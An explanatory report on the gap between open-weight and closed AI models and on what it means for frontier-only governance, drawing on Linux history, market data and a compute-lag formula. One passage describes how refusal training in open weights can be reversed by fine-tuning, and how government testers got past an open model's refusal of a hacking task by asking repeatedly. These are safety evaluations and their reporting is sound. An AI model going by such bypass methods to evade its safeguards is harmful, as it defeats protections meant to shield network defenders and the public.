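# Will open-weight AI models keep pace with closed ones, and what follows for governance

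## What open-weight models are and what keeping pace would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and others can use it only through an app or a paid programming interface. The most capable models are closed. The best open-weight models have followed some months behind, by an average of four since January 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Whether this gap shrinks, grows or holds matters a great deal to governments, because many of their existing and proposed rules cover only the companies with the most capable models.

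### Weights, training and use

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. The developer feeds in vast amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of dials until the model can predict text and then generate it. The final settings hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights, and machines large enough to load it, can run the model.

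Developers train models in stages. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad general knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on selected examples and rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

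Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current flagship of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how the second stage can improve a model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company gave its earlier model, Kimi K3, much more post-training, on hundreds of kinds of task. The model's score on one of Moonshot's own tests of long coding jobs rose from about 56% to 61%. Kimi K3 was itself open-weight, so in principle anyone with enough hardware could have tried the same without paying for the pre-training.

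TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses roughly 104 billion at a time. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, depends on the smaller number, the active weights. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per active weight per token (a word or piece of a word). By that rule, a model with 100 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and computing on this scale accounts for a large part of it.

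When someone uses a model through a company's service, the company's computers run the model and send back the answer. The company can see each request, block it, and close the user's account. Someone who runs the model on their own machines deals with nobody else, but needs machines with enough memory. At one byte per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights fills 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than any personal computer has. Many open models are much smaller, and some fit on a phone. An outside company can also host the published weights and sell access to them, so most large open models are available by several routes. For example, customers can use Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, through Amazon's cloud service or download it from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

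### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", but most of them are not. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and the training data, or at least a usable account of the data, though researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much developers must disclose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition and found that none included the "data recipe" it requires.

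Kimi K3.1 Pro is a typical case. Anyone can download the weights and get instructions for running them, but the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the licence as "kimi-k3.1-pro", which means the company wrote its own terms. For the earlier Kimi K3, Moonshot also released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. That is much more than closed developers share, but it doesn't let an outsider rebuild the model or check what text it was trained on.

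Company licences can also carry conditions that an open source licence would not. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is free for commercial use and modification. But an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The OSI definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups, so such a clause would probably fail it. Some models are fully open. A public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

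The weights matter more than the rest of the package for questions of pace and control, because they are enough to run and alter the model.

### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard after someone gets around it, and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are out. Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people have already made. The developer can't push a correction to those copies either, so a flaw discovered later stays in every product whose makers don't update it.

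Moonshot can monitor and ban people who use K3.1 Pro through its own service, but not people who run the model elsewhere. Someone with bad intentions and enough hardware therefore has a strong reason to run it themselves.

Some safeguards come with the weights. Developers can filter harmful material out of the training data, and they can train a model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help attacking a computer network. But refusal training works by adjusting the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again by training the model on harmful examples. AISI calls such refusals "often easily reversible". When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by asking again a few times. Repeated asking may work on some closed models too, and Bengio and colleagues note that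 attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. But a closed model's developer can notice the repeated attempts, ban the account and fix the weakness.

So a developer has to do any safety work before publication. Zhipu added two weeks of safety evaluation before it published GLM-5.3, citing the model's skill in cybersecurity. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights.

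All of this assumes that the weights of closed models stay private. Anyone who stole them would have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, but with a more capable model. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

### What users gain

Many users want this same lack of outside control. A law firm or hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no confidential data to anyone. Amazon (2026), in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, gives its customers' wish for control as a reason for publishing the weights, since some want to run a model on their own hardware and others want to customise it with their own data. Developers can adapt open models to legal drafting, medical note-taking or minority languages that large companies have little commercial reason to serve. Small models also work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa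 who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the handset.

Open weights also make users independent of the supplier. A company that sells access to a closed model can change it, raise its price or retire it, and everyone who has built on it has to adapt. A downloaded model stays as it is, so a hospital that has spent a year checking one version can keep using it.

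Some research requires access to a model's weights, including some of AISI's work on how models function internally. Publishing them also lets many more people test the model and look for flaws, though they may not find them.

Open-weight models can be much cheaper than closed ones, but the discount varies. A long simulated cyberattack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The discount can disappear at the top of the open range. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Moonshot launched the model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, another closed model. Open weights do let rival hosts sell the same model, subject to its licence, which makes it harder for one seller to dictate the price.

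But self-hosting takes equipment and staff. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, the share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower for those using open models than for those using closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to the tooling around the models rather than their ability.

### Lag and score gap

"Keeping pace" can refer to two measures that are often confused, the lag and the score gap. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day.

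Here is an invented example, with scores on some imaginary test:

| Date | Best closed score | Best open score | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 40 | – | – | – |
| May, year 1 | 44 | 40 | 4 months | 4 points |
| September, year 1 | 52 | 44 | 4 months | 8 points |
| January, year 2 | 68 | 52 | 4 months | 16 points |

On every date, the open model matches the closed model's score from four months earlier. Yet the score gap quadruples, because closed progress is accelerating and four months of it adds more points each time. If C(t) is the best closed score at time t and L is the lag, the score gap is C(t) − C(t − L), or roughly the lag multiplied by the rate of closed progress. The same open models could therefore be correctly described as falling behind in score or as holding their position in time. If closed progress speeds up while the score gap stays the same,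 the lag must be shrinking.

A business choosing a model today cares about the score gap and the price, while someone who defends computer networks cares more about the lag. AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the period in which defenders can use the most capable closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Figures for the lag normally count from a closed model's release, so they leave out any stronger models that companies may have but haven't released. Open models would be further behind those. The figure also depends on when the lag is measured. The lag grows day by day while the best open model stays the same, then drops when a better one comes out, so a measurement taken just after a major open release will make open models look closer than they usually are.

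### The main releases so far

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason step by step, which drew wide attention to China's open-weight developers. OpenAI followed in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Releases came faster in the second half of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a countdown page, gave 27 July as the release date for the weights. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale as a service on 23 October, and its weights were available by 5 November. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

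Moonshot planned to sell access to both Kimi models for up to two weeks before releasing the weights. Anyone measuring the lag between open and closed models has to choose which of the two dates to count. The choice matters little if the lag is several months, but it would matter a lot if the lag were only a few weeks.

### Three forecasts

Some people expect open-weight models to overtake closed ones, because many developers building on each other's work will make faster progress than any single company. Others expect them to fall further behind, because training a frontier model will eventually cost more than anyone will spend on a model they give away. A third group expects them to stay roughly the same distance behind, because open developers can keep reproducing what closed developers have achieved but find it harder to achieve it first.

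The answer matters most for frontier-only controls, the laws, agreements and company commitments that bind only the developers of the most capable models. Suppose such a rule stops every closed model from helping with some dangerous task, and open models lag by four months. Four months later, an open-weight model can do the same task, and its users can remove any safeguards. The rule has created a delay, and its value depends on how defenders use it. If open models overtake closed ones, the rule no longer provides even that delay unless it also covers the open developers who now lead. If open models fall further behind, the rule could give protection for years, but people who rely on open models for privacy or independence would have to use systems increasingly inferior to the best.

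## The case that open models will overtake closed ones, as Linux did

People who expect open-weight models to overtake closed ones usually argue from the history of Linux. In the 1990s, the companies that sold operating systems for large computers had far more money and staff than the volunteers who were writing Linux, a free alternative, but Linux still overtook their systems. They expect AI models to go the same way, for much the same reasons.

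### How Linux and Apache won

Unix, long the standard operating system for large machines, came from AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Programmers at many institutions shared and improved its code until AT&T began to enforce its claimed rights in the early 1980s. *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) traces the first formal open licences to that dispute. Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard backed competing versions of Unix. TechCentral.ie's *Linux dominates supercomputing* (2017) describes Unix as fragmented and tied to the vendors' own processors. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Finland, started Linux, a free system modelled on Unix. The first version had only a few tens of thousands of lines of code, and Torvalds emphasised to other programmers how much work remained.

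Linux won early on the most powerful machines. Unix once ran about 96% of the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Linux ran half the list by 2004, almost exactly Unix's former share by June 2013 (Hemsoth, 2013, *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run*), and all 500 machines by November 2017. Hemsoth gives two reasons. Builders of unusual machines needed to alter the operating system, and no vendor would write a custom one for each. Vendors also commonly charged for every node (a linked computer inside the machine), while a laboratory that maintained its own copy of Linux could add nodes without paying for more licences.

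Linux took much longer to overtake Unix in corporate data centres. In the second quarter of 2003, Linux servers brought in $650 million and Unix servers $4.3 billion, according to the market-research firm IDC (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003). Two years later, Linux sales had risen to $1.2 billion, while Unix sales were about $4.2 billion. "I don't believe Linux can overtake either Windows or Unix," IDC's Jean Bozman said at the time in CRN's *Windows Servers Gain Traction Over Unix*. At the end of 2007, Unix still had 33% of server revenue and Linux 12.7% (IT Jungle, 2008). But by early 2012 Linux was ahead, with 20.7% to Unix's 18.3%, according to IDC figures in *Linux Server Revenues Growing Faster Than Windows, Hit $2.4 Billion in 1Q12* (Kerner, 2012). By late 2013, quarterly sales had reached $3.4 billion for Linux and fallen to $1.3 billion for Unix, according to *Linux Server Revenues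 Rise as UNIX Falls in 3Q13* (Kerner, 2013).

Linux took about twenty years to overtake Unix, and a specialist who followed the numbers did not expect it even when the process was more than half over. Revenue probably understates how widely Linux was used, because IDC couldn't count the machines on which companies had installed a free copy themselves. But Windows still had half of server revenue in 2012, so Linux had not overtaken every proprietary rival.

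Apache, the standard second example, is a web server, a program that sends web pages to people's browsers, and it had an easier start. In 1994 Brian Behlendorf ran Wired magazine's site on a free web server from the University of Illinois. The university's programmers were slow to act on users' suggestions, so Behlendorf and six others began to pool their own fixes, and they released a substantially new version in August 1995. The Apache Group (1996) announced that by April 1996 Apache had 29% of websites and the program it grew out of had 26%. Netcraft, the firm behind those figures, found that Netscape's commercial server peaked at 17% that spring. According to InternetNews, Apache had 67% in June 2004, Microsoft 21% and Netscape 3%. Microsoft later led for a time, and then nginx, another open source program, took the lead in Netcraft's *April 2019 Web Server Survey*.

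Linux is a closer precedent for AI than Apache, because Linux had to catch up with a proprietary leader, and open AI models are also behind closed ones. The leading web server that Apache displaced was also free.

### Why many contributors can beat one company

The best-known explanation comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. His essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, first published in 1997, contrasted software that a small team builds in private with software that anyone can work on. Raymond tested the second method by running an email program, fetchmail, the way Torvalds ran Linux.

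Open-source development begins with a version that works well enough for people to use. Users run into faults, and since they have the source code, some can find the cause and write a repair. With thousands of users, a given fault will probably look simple to somebody. Raymond put this as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The coordinator puts the repairs into a new version and releases it quickly, so that people don't waste time on problems that someone else has solved.

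Raymond took up an objection from the software engineer Fred Brooks, that adding people to a project also adds coordination. If everyone has to talk to everyone, the burden grows with the square of their number. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Raymond replied that people hunting for bugs mostly need to talk to the coordinator and not to each other, so a hundred of them need about a hundred lines of communication.

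The economists Lerner and Tirole thought altruism explained only a little of why programmers work on open-source software unpaid. In their account, a programmer weighs an immediate benefit and a delayed one. The immediate benefit is a repaired program the programmer needs anyway, minus the time spent fixing it. The delayed one is reputation, which can bring job offers, investors or the respect of other programmers. Open code is unusually good for building a reputation because outsiders can see who wrote each part, how hard it was and whether it worked. Several Apache contributors got jobs at IBM and elsewhere partly on the strength of their work, and by 2000 many new contributors were company employees working on Apache as part of their regular duties.

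Companies have their own reasons to take part. A business that needs a web server can buy one, write one, or join the group improving Apache. Raymond's *Use-Value Funding Models*, a chapter of a later essay, argues that joining gives competing firms a better product for less money than any of them could get alone. They lose little by sharing, since customers don't choose between them by their web servers. Other companies gain by selling something that goes with the free program. Red Hat sold support for Linux, and Hewlett-Packard sold computers that could run it.

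According to Lerner and Tirole, it pays a company to give away its own code when the extra profit on products that go with the code exceeds the profit it could have made by selling the code. This condition is easiest to meet for a company that is too small to compete in the main market or has fallen behind the leader. They also expected firms to contribute less than the project was worth to them collectively, since each can benefit from what the others pay for.

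After that, popularity attracts more contributors and users. Programmers who want an audience go where other programmers are. Universities can teach with free code, so graduates arrive at work already knowing it, which Lerner and Tirole call the "alumni effect". Other companies then make their products work with the common version. Oracle began to support Linux in the late 1990s, followed by IBM, Dell and HP, and every major stock exchange moved to it between 2007 and 2010, according to Fortune (2013). A proprietary vendor now has to pay for improvements alone, while its rivals share the cost. Raymond concluded that closed developers "cannot win an evolutionary arms race" against communities able to put far more skilled time into a problem.

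Lerner and Tirole were more cautious about how widely this applies. Contributors can work in parallel only if someone can split the project into separate parts. A few people usually do much of the work. In one sample of Linux developers, 9% made over 38% of the contributions. Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will contribute. When Netscape opened part of its browser code in 1998, outside developers sent in only about two dozen postings.

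Raymond's argument also assumes that computers are cheap, which was safe to assume for software in 1997. The only scarce resource was skilled attention, and open projects died when their developers lost interest, never for lack of machines. Training a large AI model takes a great many machines, so anyone who applies the argument to AI has to explain how contributors can obtain them or do without them.

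### The forecast for AI

In an internal memo in April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued that Google and OpenAI would lose to the hobbyists and university groups building on Meta's first Llama model. Someone had leaked the model's weights in early March, and within weeks these groups had taught it to follow instructions, shrunk it to run on a laptop and given it the ability to handle images. The memo's full text appears in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) named Sernau as its author after it leaked in May.

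The memo attributes much of this to a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in them. LoRA leaves a table W unchanged and learns two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. Sernau put the cost of such a correction at around $100 for popular model sizes, which almost anyone with an idea could afford.

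The corrections also add up. One person can improve how a model follows instructions, a second can build on that to improve its conversation, and together these corrections can change the model more deeply than any one of them could. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch discards all these improvements. So Sernau expected quick, cheap work on small models to beat slow, expensive work on large ones. He also thought trade secrets wouldn't protect the large companies, because their researchers kept leaving for competitors. He concluded, without giving a date, that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models unless OpenAI changes its stance.

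The evidence at the time made open models look closer to ChatGPT than they were. Sernau described the best of them as already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and cited one that cost $100 to train. In a comparison with ChatGPT, people preferred that model's answers or had no preference more than half the time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) later compared models of that period on school mathematics, short programming problems and factual questions. Even Llama 2, a much stronger model that Meta published in July 2023, had a combined score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free ChatGPT. People judging chat answers had evidently missed most of this gap.

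Patel and Ahmad said when they published the memo that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed, as The Verge's *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real* reports. Google has followed part of Sernau's advice by publishing the weights of small models, the Gemma family, but it has kept its strongest models, Gemini, closed.

Sernau was right that open models would attract a crowd of developers. Models made by individuals and loosely organised groups account for about half of all downloads from Hugging Face (2026), and industry's share of development there fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025. But the open models closest to the frontier come from companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu, which train very large models of their own.

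Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared open AI models to Linux in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. By his account, the big technology companies each invested in their own closed version of Unix, and few people could imagine advanced software being developed any other way. Linux first caught on because it was cheap and developers could change it, and it later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop similarly, and Meta's Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

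Zuckerberg's version of the forecast was the easiest to check, and it was wrong about both the date and the company. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Cloutier and colleagues recall it as the release that squashed the momentum open models had just gained from DeepSeek. Meta has since turned to closed models.

In January 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was a sign that open source models were surpassing proprietary ones. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 initially scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's first reasoning model. An updated R1 caught up with that model in May, but Google and OpenAI had released better ones by then.

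The most confident statements of 2026 are less definite about which models will lead. "Open models caught up on capability and price," according to Mozilla, whose chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares this to the browser wars, when an open community kept a single company from owning access to the web. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* more cautiously describes open models as approaching parity on certain tasks, including coding. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Meta and Microsoft also signed, starts with the history of open source software too. Its signatories want businesses to reserve frontier models for frontier problems and use cheaper ones for everything else. They are predicting that open models will get most of the work, which could happen even if closed models stay ahead permanently.

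### Overtaking on capability

Open models could overtake closed ones in capability, or they could remain less capable but still account for most use because they are cheaper and good enough. Linux overtook Unix, at least, in both capability and use.

Cloutier and colleagues have the strongest evidence that open models could overtake closed ones in capability. They divide the history of language models into three eras, defined by scaling, step-by-step reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era they chose tests that mattered at the time and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. In the first era, Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, in July 2024, about seventeen months later. In the second, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8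 months, though GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

The catch-up time has roughly halved with each era. If that continued, the next two would take about 2.4 and 1.2 months. But repeated halving never takes a number below zero, so the trend suggests that open models will follow more closely, not that they will take the lead. It also rests on only three eras, each with its own tests. The researchers describe a closed developer making an advance and others working out how to copy it, rather than many contributors out-building a single company. A closed developer began each of the three eras, and an open developer would have to begin one for open models to take a lasting lead.

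An open model is ahead in some results. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the combined tests for the third era, and it debuted in first place in a public contest where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. On a broader index, which Mozilla took from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

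### Winning most of the use

The case for the second kind of overtaking is stronger. A more capable model is worth paying extra for only if the job needs it. Mozilla illustrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from earlier in 2026, using tasks graded by how long they would take a skilled person. An open model could also do the tasks under eight hours, and neither kind was reliable beyond about twelve, so the closed model was worth the extra money only in between. As both kinds improve, that range shifts to longer tasks, and open models can do more ordinary work.

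Among developers who can switch easily, open models may already be ahead. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many competing models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models by tokens had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek took first place by number of requests on 3 August, after Google had held it for 51 weeks. On a similar service run by Vercel, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

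These services are a small and unusual part of the market, as Constellation Research warns about Vercel's. Their customers have deliberately made it easy to change models. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and every open model that someone runs on their own machines. To give some sense of the wider scale, Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid programming interface at the end of March. But that compares August with March and leaves out the ChatGPT app. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, so half used both.

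Lower prices are a large part of open models' appeal. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) cites two 2025 papers that found open models 70% to 90% cheaper than closed models of equal ability. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower. These savings may not last everywhere. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old price, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla had recorded.

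In July 2026 Mozilla put open models at about a third of all use but only 4% of revenue, which implies that a given amount of use brought in about a twelfth as much money when the model was open. Revenue also understated how widely Linux was used, and users of open models can fairly regard the difference as savings. But buyers still pay heavily for the best closed models, and closed developers can spend that money on training the next model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it launched its coding agent in May 2025.

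## The cases for a widening gap and for a steady lag

People who expect closed developers to widen their lead usually start with revenue like Anthropic's. Developers use it to buy chips, which they use to build better models that customers will pay for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

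Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Ho thinks developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, because better methods won't make up the whole difference. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

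### Why closed developers might pull away

The gap can keep growing only if a lead in one model helps a developer build the next. The most obvious way it could help is by bringing in revenue. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* suggests that open developers may eventually have too little revenue to cover their rising research costs and may stop trying to match Claude and GPT.

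But a successful model doesn't hold its share of the market for long. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter. The median top-tier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the share such models lost. A developer therefore has to keep releasing better models to hold its position. The market was growing so fast, though, that the median top-tier model still on sale a year later brought in about as much money as before. Some of the rivals are also closed developers, so this competition can reduce one company's lead without helping open models.

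Closed developers may also learn more from their users. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, thinks this favours companies whose models people use for real jobs. A company that runs a coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex can see where the model fails, and could train on that feedback directly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls this the first clear technical area that closed developers can dominate. A developer that publishes its weights sees only the use that passes through its own service.

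This advantage could grow as models take on more work in law, accounting and healthcare. Anyone can train on the vast amount of code online, but the material for these other jobs is more often private. Trailing companies still have some access to it. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and trailing companies, many of them Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

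Closed developers could also keep their best models to themselves for longer. *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that developers will delay offering these models through their paid APIs, partly to stop competitors from training on the outputs and partly to save scarce computing capacity for more profitable uses.

Finally, open developers may stop publishing their weights. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that most Chinese developers' core strategy is much closer to OpenAI's or Anthropic's than their open releases suggest. If so, they might keep a model closed once it was valuable enough. Alibaba showed signs of moving toward closed models in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, but Baidu had earlier given up its commitment to them after DeepSeek published R1.

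### Why open developers might follow at a steady distance

Lambert also made one of the clearest forecasts of a steady lag. Every four to six months, a new open model leads people to say that open models have never been closer to the frontier. Lambert (2026), though a prominent advocate of open models, called this story overblown in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. In February, Lambert put the gap at a steady six months or so and thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. In *Podcast #21*, recorded in December, Lambert (2026) put Chinese open models four to six months behind and American ones usually eight to nine, with Amazon's Ergo closer at six.

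In this account, closed developers keep making new kinds of valuable work possible. Everyone else then knows that the work can be done and roughly what to aim for. Open developers eventually reach the same level, but by then the closed developers have moved on to something else.

Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute. But Epoch AI points out that copying always takes some time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would be improving its own models in the meantime.

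Greater spending hasn't always kept the leaders in front either. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, says Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok have regularly fallen behind the best Chinese developers while spending more. Patel thinks Moonshot's staff are probably as skilled as those at the American labs, and that its main handicap is a shortage of compute.

Lambert can imagine open models taking the lead, but only through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to combine separately trained expert models or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. Lambert thinks China is the most likely place for this, because developers there build openly on each other's work.

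But Lambert doesn't expect a steady lag in everything. In Interconnects in April, Lambert expected American closed labs to "clearly draw ahead", and was surprised that the gap wasn't already growing, given their advantage in compute. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different kinds of work. Lambert expects open developers to keep pace on established tests, especially in coding, but to struggle in newer areas where training data is private and there are few good tests.

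### A formula for the lag

Simple arithmetic can show why a large disadvantage in compute might produce only a modest lag. Suppose a follower trains its models with 1/k of the leader's compute, and both increase their training compute g-fold a year. Both also use the same methods, which improve so that each year, training a model of the same ability takes 1/r as much compute as the year before. The lag, L, is the number of years since the leader had a model as good as the follower's is today.

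1. Call the leader's training compute today C. The follower has C/k.
2. L years ago, the leader had only C/gᴸ.
3. Its methods were also rᴸ times less efficient. With today's methods, a developer could produce the same old model with C/(g × r)ᴸ.
4. The follower's model matches that old model if C/k = C/(g × r)ᴸ, which means that (g × r)ᴸ = k.
5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives **L = ln k / ln(g × r)**.

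With round numbers of k = 10, g = 4 and r = 3, the leader's compute and methods together improve twelvefold a year, so the lag is ln 10 / ln 12, or 0.93 years (about 11 months). A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is this close because the leader had the equivalent of a tenth of its present compute 11 months ago. A follower with a hundredth of the compute would be only twice as far behind, at 22 months.

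The same calculation can also give k from a measured lag. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months, which makes L a third of a year and k the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. A developer that far behind would have nearly half the leader's training compute.

More recent estimates change these results, mainly because r is so uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5, the average growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates r at about 3, based on the falling prices of open models after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. One way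 of averaging the data in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an r of 60.

With g = 5, these values of r give the following results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency (r) | Lag if the follower has a tenth of the compute | k implied by a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10 months | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7 months | 3.7 |
| 50 | 5 months | 6.3 |
| 60 | 5 months | 6.7 |

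Even at the fastest estimated rate of progress, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be more than four months behind. Either the best open developers have much more than a tenth of the leaders' compute for their main training runs, or they get help that the formula leaves out, or both. Ho's tenfold figure covers all the companies' compute spending, including experiments and serving customers, so the difference between individual training runs may be smaller.

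In terms of the formula, the forecasts differ on how k will change. If k stays the same, so does the lag. If k rises, the lag grows, and if k falls below 1, the lag becomes negative, meaning the follower has taken the lead. A rise in k would widen the gap gradually. Suppose r is 10 and the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year, while the followers' grows 2.5-fold, the same rate as worldwide sales of AI computing power. Then k doubles every year, and the lag grows by about two months a year.

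The leaders may not be able to outgrow the chip supply for long, though. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world has, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top labs may hold a much larger share of the total within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. Slower growth in the leaders' compute could stop k from rising, but it would also lengthen the lag for any given k, because the leader would take longer to improve by the same factor. With g = 2.5 and r = 10, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of nearly nine months instead of seven.

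### What the formula leaves out

Followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI's Ho guesses that this reduces the compute they need several-fold. A threefold saving would cut a tenfold compute disadvantage to 3.3-fold, and with g = 5 and r = 10 the lag would fall from seven months to less than four. Training on outputs favours the forecast of a steady lag, since it helps followers get close to the leader but gives them no obvious way to overtake. If closed developers managed to prevent it, the lag would grow.

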